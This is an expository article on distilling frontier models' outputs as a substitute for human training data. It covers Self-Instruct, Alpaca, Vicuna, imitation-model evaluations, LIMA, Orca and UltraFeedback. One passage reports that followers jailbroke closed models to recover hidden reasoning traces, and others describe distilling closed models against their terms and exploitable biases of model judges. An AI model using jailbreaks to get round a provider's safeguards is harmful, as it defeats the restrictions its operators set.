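# Distillation from frontier models as a substitute for human training data, and what it does to follower catch-up

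## Human data in assistant training, and what distillation replaces

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers first used it to compress large neural networks into small ones that cost less to run. Since 2023 the word has also described a commercial practice in which a developer behind the frontier (a follower) trains its model on answers from the model of a developer at the frontier (a leader), instead of paying people to write and rank examples. Researchers and companies disagree about how much time this saves a follower. The time saved affects how quickly capabilities spread between developers, and it would matter more if AI systems came to speed up AI research.

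The human work at stake belongs mostly to post-training, the phase that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, a developer runs a language model over an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a high probability to each next token. The resulting model can continue a document but often fails to do what a user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, produced three more story assignments. Their remedy was a sequence of training stages that led to OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and Meta and a large volunteer project soon adopted the same sequence.

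It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write prompts and good answers to them, called demonstrations, and the developer continues next-token training on those answers. For a prompt $x$ and a human-written answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model would have been likely to write what the person wrote.

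Next come preference data. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to one prompt, and people say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The developer uses the pairs to train a reward model: a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$. For a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

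$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. People supply only the prompts at this stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

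The effect was large enough that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training also took far less computing than pretraining. The reinforcement-learning stage of the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues put the cost of data collection at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. In 2022, at least, distillation could therefore replace only a small part of the total cost. A trained workforce, a stream of realistic prompts, and time were harder to come by than money.

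### The size of the human effort

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, using a screening test to select them. The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and customers wrote the other 1,430. The labelers did somewhat less writing than that count suggests, because they often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, which the researchers recombined into multiple training items. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the labelers' own prompts. The ranking set had 33,207 training prompts, which gave at least 199,000 pairs, and the reinforcement-learning set had 31,144 prompts, all from customers and none with a human label. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged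 each comparison, to limit costs.

Meta's effort a year later was much larger. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found that much of the public instruction data they started with lacked variety and quality, and they got better results when they set aside millions of those examples in favour of a few thousand from their own vendors. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. One reason they shifted effort elsewhere was that, in a manual check of 180 examples, answers sampled from the fine-tuned model were often as good as the ones people had written. The check was small, but it suggests that for ordinary requests, human-written answers were already losing their advantage over a model's.

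The annotators put their effort into comparisons instead. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, chose the better one, and marked how much better it was. Meta collected 1,418,091 such comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as the vendors brought in more annotators and the annotators worked faster. More than half of the comparisons arrived in the final four batches. A firm that repeated this with the same money would still have had to build up that workforce. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with the amount of data when Meta stopped.

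OpenAssistant was an attempt to get such data without either budget. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks on a website. The volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, labelled messages and ranked replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. About 69,600 of the messages were assistant replies, roughly two and a half times Meta's count of demonstrations. Quality control was looser than a paid vendor's, though, and a small group of very active users wrote a significant share of the messages. Moderators dealt with spam and trolling, and the project kept a leaderboard of likely offenders to help them.

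### What had to happen in order

Much of this work is easy to split among people. Thousands of volunteers can write replies at the same time, and so can paid contractors. Other parts have to be done in order, because each step can start only after the previous one is finished.

The chain of dependencies starts with the prompts. GPT-3 did not follow instructions well, so few users of its plain interface typed them, and OpenAI had no realistic instructions to train on. Labelers had to invent the prompts for a first model, which OpenAI released in beta in early 2021. Only then could OpenAI gather instructions from customers. After that, a fine-tuned model has to produce answers before people can rank them, training the reward model requires those rankings, and reinforcement learning requires the reward model.

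The loop then repeats because, as Touvron and colleagues found, a reward model quickly loses accuracy once the assistant's answers differ from the kind it learned to score. So before each new round of tuning, they collected new comparisons of answers from the latest version, going through five versions in all. More annotators shorten each round, but they cannot judge answers from a version that does not exist yet. Judging also got harder as the model improved, and annotators could barely see a difference between the answers in a growing share of pairs.

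OpenAssistant skipped this step. Its volunteers instead ranked replies that other volunteers had written, because the site was already collecting those rankings for quality control. Reinforcement learning then had mixed results. It raised the chat rating of a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's earlier LLaMA model from 979 to 1068, but lowered its score on a coding test from 0.20 to 0.15. Köpf and colleagues suspected that the source of the rankings explained part of the shortfall against InstructGPT, which is plausible, but they had not tested it.

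A strong teacher shortens the chain in two places. Because it already follows instructions, a follower that has prompts can obtain a full set of demonstrations from it in one go, without first building and releasing a weak assistant of its own. The teacher can also replace the annotators who compare answers. The follower must still wait for its own latest model to produce those answers, but judging them no longer takes a week of human labour.

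Preference judgements are also much cheaper to get from a model than from people. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs $1 to $10 or more and a model's costs less than one cent. A preference set the size of Llama 2's would therefore cost between $1.4 million and $14 million from people and less than about $14,000 from a model. These totals rely on one practitioner's rough estimates, and comparing them assumes that human and model judgements are equally valuable.

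Distillation has replaced some kinds of human data more than others. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert argues that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He writes that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people still have to create benchmarks and their correct answers. He dates the change to GPT-4-class models and considers Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo too unreliable to generate or supervise training data. That judgement is stricter than Meta's check of 180 examples would suggest, but a model that matches an annotator on a sample may still be too unreliable to run a data pipeline.

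### What the student receives

The technical and the everyday meaning of distillation differ in the signal that passes from teacher to student.

The technical meaning comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier gives each possible class $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/\tau)}$$

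The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities of wrong answers have more influence on training. The student computes its own probabilities $p_k$ at the same temperature, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. When the correct label is known, Hinton and colleagues add a second term that uses it, usually with a much lower weight.

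The probabilities a teacher model assigns to wrong answers are useful because they show which classes are similar. In the paper's example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will do so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot. In the paper's speech-recognition experiment, a model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of test frames (short slices of audio) correctly. When trained on the same 3% with the probabilities of a teacher that had seen all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on the full set.

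In a language model the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the same loss applies at every position $j$ of a text:

$$L_{\text{token}} = -\sum_j \sum_k q(k \mid x, y_{<j}) \, \log p(k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Kim and Rush proposed an alternative for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over whole outputs, but the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute the sum. They replaced it with a single output $\hat{y}$ that the teacher considers very probable, found by beam search, a procedure that extends several partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable:

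$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x) \;\approx\; -\sum_j \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

The right-hand side is the SFT loss from above, with the teacher's text in place of the person's. A follower that buys answers through an interface gets sampled text rather than beam search output, but it trains on that text with the same formula, so it needs no new training method.

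In a made-up example of what each signal contains, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the teacher answers "It is Canberra", and each word counts as one token.

| Position | Teacher's probabilities (invented) | Text returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It 0.55, Canberra 0.35, The 0.08, all others 0.02 | It |
| 2 | is 0.93, was 0.05, all others 0.02 | is |
| 3 | Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.07, Melbourne 0.02, all others 0.01 | Canberra |

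Suppose that at position 3 the student gives Canberra 0.60, Melbourne 0.31, Sydney 0.04 and everything else 0.05. Both losses push Canberra up. Under $L_{\text{token}}$ (at temperature 1) the push on each token is proportional to the gap between teacher and student, so Melbourne falls a long way and Sydney rises slightly, from 0.04 towards 0.07. Under $L_{\text{seq}}$ the target for every token except Canberra is zero, so Sydney falls along with Melbourne. The student gets the right answer either way, but text alone doesn't show that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne, or that "Canberra" would also have been a good way to begin the answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, the full middle column would hold 96,000 numbers for this answer, while the right-hand column holds three words.

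A follower can't use $L_{\text{token}}$ with an interface that returns only text, because the middle column stays on the leader's servers. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, lists access to the teacher's distribution as an assumption of the method. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text token by token, also needs the teacher's probabilities. A follower could send the same prompt a hundred times and count the answers, but that costs a hundred times as much and would give only rough estimates of the large probabilities and none of the tiny ones.

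One practical advantage of text is that any student can train on it. Lambert points out that matching probabilities token by token often requires teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. Models from different developers usually split it differently. It is hard to tell from Hinton and colleagues' experiment how much the poorer signal in text hurts a follower in practice, because the experiment concerned a small speech model with a fixed set of labels. A follower with a large budget for queries can make up for some of the loss by collecting more text.

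### Whose model is the teacher?

News coverage and company statements often use the one word for arrangements that have little in common beyond the training loss.

In the simplest case, a developer distills its own model. For Llama 2, Meta sampled several answers per prompt from its 70-billion-parameter model, used the reward model to pick the best, and trained the smaller models on those picks. Lambert describes it as common for a laboratory to train a large model for internal use and generate data with it for its other models. The developer has the weights, so it can use either loss, and it needs nobody's permission. It gets cheaper models, but no capability passes from a leader to a follower.

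A follower can also distill another developer's open model, one whose weights anyone can download, if the licence allows it. With the weights, it can compute every probability and read the full reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many recent models write before their final answer. The follower needs to check the licence in each case. Köpf and colleagues built on three families of open models and noted that Pythia and Falcon had permissive licences, while LLaMA's was non-commercial. Distilling an open model does spread capability between developers, with the consent of the one that released it, but the follower is learning from the best open model, which may be much less capable than the leader's best.

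The contested arrangement is distilling a closed model against its terms of service. The first ChatGPT imitations of 2023, Alpaca and Vicuna, were trained on answers from OpenAI's closed models, and Lambert calls it common practice to distill closed models into smaller open ones. The follower gets only text, and since reasoning models arrived it doesn't get all of that, because closed interfaces stopped returning the reasoning traces. Lambert reports that followers responded by turning to open teachers and by jailbreaking more aggressively, using prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions and recover the hidden trace. Distilling a closed model could do the most for a follower's catch-up, because the teacher can be the leader's best public model. It is also the least documented arrangement, since a developer that breaks a supplier's terms has good reason to leave that out of its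 technical report.

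## 2023: Assistants trained on ChatGPT's answers

To collect a closed model's answers, a follower first needs prompts to send, and OpenAI had waited for customers to supply realistic ones. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) showed how to avoid that wait by having a language model write the prompts as well as the answers. Three months later, researchers at Stanford used the method to make Alpaca, and within weeks another university group had trained Vicuna on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Both groups reported that their models' answers were close in quality to those of OpenAI's models. By May 2023, a team at Berkeley had evidence that such reports relied on the wrong kind of test.

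### How Self-Instruct works

Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks with the help of their labmates, each with an instruction and one worked example. A program put these seed tasks into a pool and then repeated four steps, in which GPT-3 did all the writing.

1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds, and lists them as tasks 1 to 8. GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
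2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction describes a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. The prompt for this step includes 31 labelled examples.
3. GPT-3 completes the example. For most tasks it writes an input, if the instruction needs one, and then the answer. For classification tasks it picks the answer and then writes an input to fit. When GPT-3 wrote the input first, the answers came out lopsided: for a task about detecting grammar errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
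4. The program discards faulty or repetitive material and adds the rest to the pool.

To catch repetition, the program compares each new instruction with every existing one using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. In its usual form, for two texts of $m$ and $n$ words whose longest common sequence of words (in the same order, with gaps allowed) has length $L$, the similarity is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

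A new instruction enters the pool only if its similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. For example, the invented instructions "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" share five words in the same order. Counting those words in both instructions gives 10 of the 13 total words, a score of 0.77, so the program would keep only the instruction that came first. The filter compares only wording, so the same request in different words could pass. Simpler rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, answers that just repeat the input, and examples that give different answers to the same input.

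GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples this way, for about $600. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and judged 58% of the answers acceptable, but only 54% of the examples valid in every part. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material still raised its score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar language tasks. An early version of InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

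GPT-3 was both teacher and student in this experiment, so apart from the seed tasks, it was trained only on text it could already write. Before the training, it had usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop. It most likely improved because it learned to answer in roughly the right form, using knowledge it already had. Human ratings on a separate set of 252 everyday instructions nearly levelled off as the training set grew past about 16,000 generated instructions.

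Wang and colleagues then tried distillation from a stronger model. They kept the generated instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003, OpenAI's best general-purpose model at the time, rewrite all the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings after training on the rewritten answers than after training on its own.

### Alpaca

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the stronger model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 instructions and their answers from the same 175 seed tasks. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on this data. They also made generating the data cheaper. According to *Stanford Alpaca*, the notes that accompany the project's code, they generated 20 instructions per request, produced one example per instruction instead of two or three, and stopped treating classification tasks separately.

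Alpaca's training data cost less than $500, or under a cent per example. Training took three hours on eight GPUs, which most cloud providers would have rented out for less than $100. An academic group could afford this, and it gave Alpaca almost twice as many demonstrations as Meta collected for Llama 2 later that year. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Alpaca: a strong open source instruction following model*, one participant quoted the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought people did not realise what a big deal this cheap retraining was.

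The evidence that Alpaca matched its teacher, text-davinci-003, was thin. The five student authors compared the two models' answers to everyday instructions that Wang and colleagues had written for testing, without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues found this surprising and warned that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also reported that Alpaca seemed to make things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. Readers who don't know the fact could easily miss an error like that in a fluent answer.

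The group restricted Alpaca to academic use because of LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's ban on using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and the lack of adequate safety measures. It later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and its weak content filters.

### Vicuna and the 90% figure

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed 17 days after Alpaca and used prompts that real users had written for their own purposes, rather than generated ones. LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at Berkeley and several other universities, gathered about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people shared their chats with ChatGPT. The conversations ran over several turns, whereas each Alpaca example was a single exchange. LMSYS didn't have to pay for the answers or query OpenAI. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the conversations took one day on eight GPUs and cost around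 $300.

LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk and the note "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4". LMSYS used GPT-4 to generate 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role play, estimation, coding and maths. For each question, it put Vicuna's answer and a rival's answer into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. It then added up each model's scores.

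| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna relative to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (no assistant training) | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The claim comes from the 92% in the bottom row, a ratio of average marks that is hard to interpret. Vicuna's own total varied by 66 points depending on the opponent, so GPT-4 was evidently grading each answer relative to the one beside it. Even the untuned base model scores high on this scale. Dividing LLaMA-13B's 513 points by ChatGPT's 693 gives it roughly 74% of ChatGPT's quality (the two totals come from different pairings), though base models of this kind often fail to follow instructions at all. By this measure, fine-tuning raised the model from about 74% to 92%. LMSYS also counted individual questions, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer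 at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of them, which suggests a larger gap than the 92% does.

Another problem was that GPT-4, the judge, was poor at assessing coding and maths, as LMSYS noted in its announcement. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. With a worked reference answer in the prompt, that fell to three. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Padding misled it less often. It preferred an answer with a needlessly repeated list in only 8.7% of cases, against 91.3% for GPT-3.5. Newer judges still differ on length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judge models favoured longer answers,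 Claude mildly favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

GPT-4 was still a reasonable stand-in for human judges. Leaving out ties, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The larger weakness of the 90% figure was therefore probably that it averaged over different kinds of question. In the follow-up study, Vicuna's win rate was close to GPT-3.5's on humanities questions (47.5% against 53.8%) but far below it on maths (18.0% against 63.8%). A single score for general quality hid that difference, and anyone who read it as a measure of capability would have greatly overestimated how far the follower had caught up.

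### Testing the copies on questions with known answers

Several groups reported near-parity with ChatGPT in spring 2023, and some commentators concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested that conclusion. Most of the Berkeley researchers who wrote it had built their own imitation model, Koala, a month earlier, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. The published version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), describes the experiments in full.

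"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested models trained on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of imitation data and the size of the base model separately. The data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and the base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The main dataset resembled Vicuna's: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a corpus that compares them with human experts' answers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat platform. All of this was already on the public web.

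For the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers compared students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers left out coding prompts because the workers could not review them reliably. The researchers also tested the students on four benchmarks with fixed correct answers: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions about topics in Wikipedia), HumanEval (small programming tasks) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

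Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and Gudibande and colleagues write that the quality initially surprised them. But training on the broad dataset produced no gain over the untuned base model on any of the four benchmarks, and scores fell on some of them.

One pair of answers helps explain the discrepancy. The prompt asked how actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning improve on an older algorithm, REINFORCE. Both models gave an overview, a numbered list and a summary. ChatGPT's list was mostly correct, but the student's was wrong throughout. It included, for instance, the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard algorithm has no critic. Someone who doesn't know the subject would have little reason to prefer either answer.

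The researchers also measured how closely the students copied ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so the researchers compared two such answers to get a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA-13B | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
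| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the answers of the student trained on 150 million tokens were nearly as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's were to each other. The student had fully picked up the authoritative tone by 20 million tokens, while its use of lists kept developing. A student that knows less than its teacher but sounds as confident is arguably worse to rely on than one that sounds unsure.

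Imitation might plausibly even encourage made-up answers, an argument Gudibande and colleagues credit to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among others. Suppose ChatGPT's answer contains a date that LLaMA never learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning still trains LLaMA to state that date confidently. After thousands of such examples, LLaMA may learn to supply specific details whether or not it learned them in pretraining. On this view, it is safer to fine-tune a model on answers containing only facts it could have learned in pretraining. The experiments were consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the effect.

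### Narrow imitation, more data and better base models

Imitation did transfer some ability when the researchers trained for a single task. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and, separately, summarise 200,000 passages. They compared student models trained on these targeted sets with student models trained on the broad conversational mix.

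| Student and imitation data | Natural Questions (%) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B, none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Trained on only a few thousand targeted question-and-answer pairs, the 13-billion-parameter student closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT on factual questions, and half of the gap in summarising. It is hard to tell how much of the factual gain came from facts in the data and how much from practice at retrieving facts LLaMA already had.

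Broad data raised the smaller student's summarising score from 22.1 to 28.7, almost as much as targeted data did, though Gudibande and colleagues describe the gain from broad data as slight. Part of that improvement may be a matter of form, because ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Form probably also contributed to the fall on Natural Questions, which requires an exact match, because a chatty model tends to write more than the short answer required. The researchers attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks. The broad students may therefore have lost less knowledge than the drop from 20 to 15 suggests, though the table contains no evidence that they gained any.

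Gudibande and colleagues also compared collecting more imitation data with starting from a better base model. Most benchmark scores, and the ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4, stayed roughly flat as the broad dataset grew. Using a larger base model raised nearly all of these scores and ratings. They concluded that developers of open models would gain more from improving their base models than from collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

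I would be wrong to read that as advice about cost.

The comparison leaves out how much computing each option requires. LMSYS lists 135,000 GPU-hours for pretraining LLaMA-13B, about 700 times the 192 GPU-hours (one day on eight GPUs) it took to turn that model into Vicuna. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-2 is older than LLaMA and was pretrained on different data. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that they used size as a proxy for base model quality.

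Zheng and colleagues got a more favourable result for imitation on MMLU, one of the same benchmarks. Fine-tuning LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations raised its score from 35.2 to 47.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 47.0 to 52.1 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The gain increased with the amount of data, up to 370 million tokens, more than twice the largest amount in the Berkeley experiments. Training settings also differed, and neither group tested what caused the disagreement. It is therefore less certain that broad imitation adds nothing on benchmarks than that it leaves most of the gap open. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 on MMLU, so the larger model had closed about a fifth of the gap.

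### How far the negative result reaches

The finding applies most clearly to a developer with a weak base model that trains on a modest number of ordinary chat answers. Gudibande and colleagues note that they used simple methods for choosing prompts and only supervised fine-tuning, so the teacher never judged the student's own answers. They also suspected that ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the benchmark questions, which would have exaggerated the gap. They thought matching ChatGPT broadly by imitation might take a far larger and more varied dataset, closer in scale to pretraining data, and they did not know whether that was feasible.

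"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also argues that a follower whose base model is as capable as another developer's can easily copy the persona and behaviour of that developer's assistant without paying for fine-tuning data. Some of ChatGPT's caution transferred too, as students produced less toxic text when trained on more imitation data. This part of the paper has held up well in practice, given Lambert's account of how far model-written answers have since displaced human ones in SFT. The benchmark tests contradicted the belief that cheap imitation would erase the advantage of closed models, at least for the students and methods of 2023.

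### LIMA: a thousand examples without a teacher

Zheng and colleagues also trained a version of the small Vicuna on only 3,000 selected conversations. It scored almost ten points lower on MMLU than the version trained on the full dataset, but GPT-4 gave the two nearly the same average score, 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10. If a few thousand examples are enough to learn the style, a follower might not need a teacher model for it.

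Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* with 1,000 examples, none generated by a stronger model. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 short stories from Reddit and 50 items from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 examples themselves in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples, with no reinforcement learning.

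On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues had trained on the full 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003. Because the two models had the same base, this is the most direct comparison from that year between a small amount of careful human data and a large amount of cheap distilled data. But the training answers also differed in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their source. Alpaca had learned from short answers, while LIMA's forum answers averaged more than 500 tokens, and raters may have preferred the extra detail.

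Smaller experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggested that data quality and variety were what mattered. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many answers made no visible difference. In a separate test of the large model, adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

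Zhou and colleagues explained these results with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If a thousand good examples are enough to teach assistant style, distilling that style from a leader saves a follower little more than the tedious work of writing them. They did acknowledge that this writing was demanding and hard to scale up, and that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product.

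LIMA's main evidence, however, was preference ratings, which had also made the ChatGPT imitations look better than they were. Such ratings can show that 1,000 examples are enough to produce answers people like, but they are a poor test of whether further training could add capability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned the same kind of base model on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples from a specific task. The task-specific training gave far better accuracy on school maths and on questions that require several steps. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the maths problems, the LIMA-trained model won more often, even though many of its answers were wrong.

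Later research has supported LIMA's claim about style and weakened its claim about capability. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarizes the follow-up work as showing that much of the difference between a base model and an assistant lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied. The larger remaining opportunity for distillation was therefore in reasoning.

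### Orca: explanations in place of bare answers

*Orca*, a June 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), argued that earlier student models had learned the style of large models but not how those models reached their answers. A short answer gives the student little to learn from. If a maths problem comes with only the number 42, for instance, the fine-tuning loss covers a token or two, and the student can lower it by memorising the answer. If the answer comes with each intermediate step, the loss covers those steps too, and the student practises producing them.

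To get such answers, the researchers added instructions to each query telling the teacher to explain its answer, for example by thinking step by step or by responding as if to a five-year-old. They took the queries from FLAN, a large public collection of language tasks, and gathered about 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. The student was again LLaMA with 13 billion parameters. They trained it first on ChatGPT's responses and then on GPT-4's, which were typically longer and more complex.

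Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and roughly matched ChatGPT there. It beat Vicuna by 42% on a collection of professional and academic exams, where it remained somewhat behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 was well ahead on both. Vicuna and Orca had base models of the same size and family, so the gap between them had to come from the fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the Berkeley result.

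Orca differed from Vicuna in more than its explanations, however. It had dozens of times as many examples, a stronger second teacher, and queries that looked more like benchmark questions than ordinary chats do. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works better when the data resemble the test, and had suggested that a much larger and more varied dataset might do more. Orca's results are consistent with both. They showed that a student could learn more from a teacher than its manner of speaking, but not how much of the gain came from the explanations. Work on reasoning models in 2025 gave much stronger evidence that worked solutions can transfer ability from teacher to student.

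## 2023–2024: Model judgements in place of human preference labels

Alpaca, Vicuna and Orca were trained to copy answers. InstructGPT and Llama 2 were also trained on comparisons between answers, which people had to make. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) observed that the leading companies had widely adopted this kind of training, while open models hardly used it, mainly for lack of data. To supply that data, it used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

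Lambert cites Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022 and uses for its Claude models, as the earliest documented large-scale use of a model to judge answers. In this method, a language model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. UltraFeedback later released a frontier model's judgements as a dataset that anyone could download, including developers with no such model of their own.

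### Building UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues began with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, the site that had supplied Vicuna's conversations, and some of the others were trick questions based on misconceptions or false premises. For each prompt, a program randomly chose four models from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. The pool deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. Models in one family tend to write alike, so the same style appeared in both good and bad answers, and a model trained on the scores was less likely to confuse style with quality.

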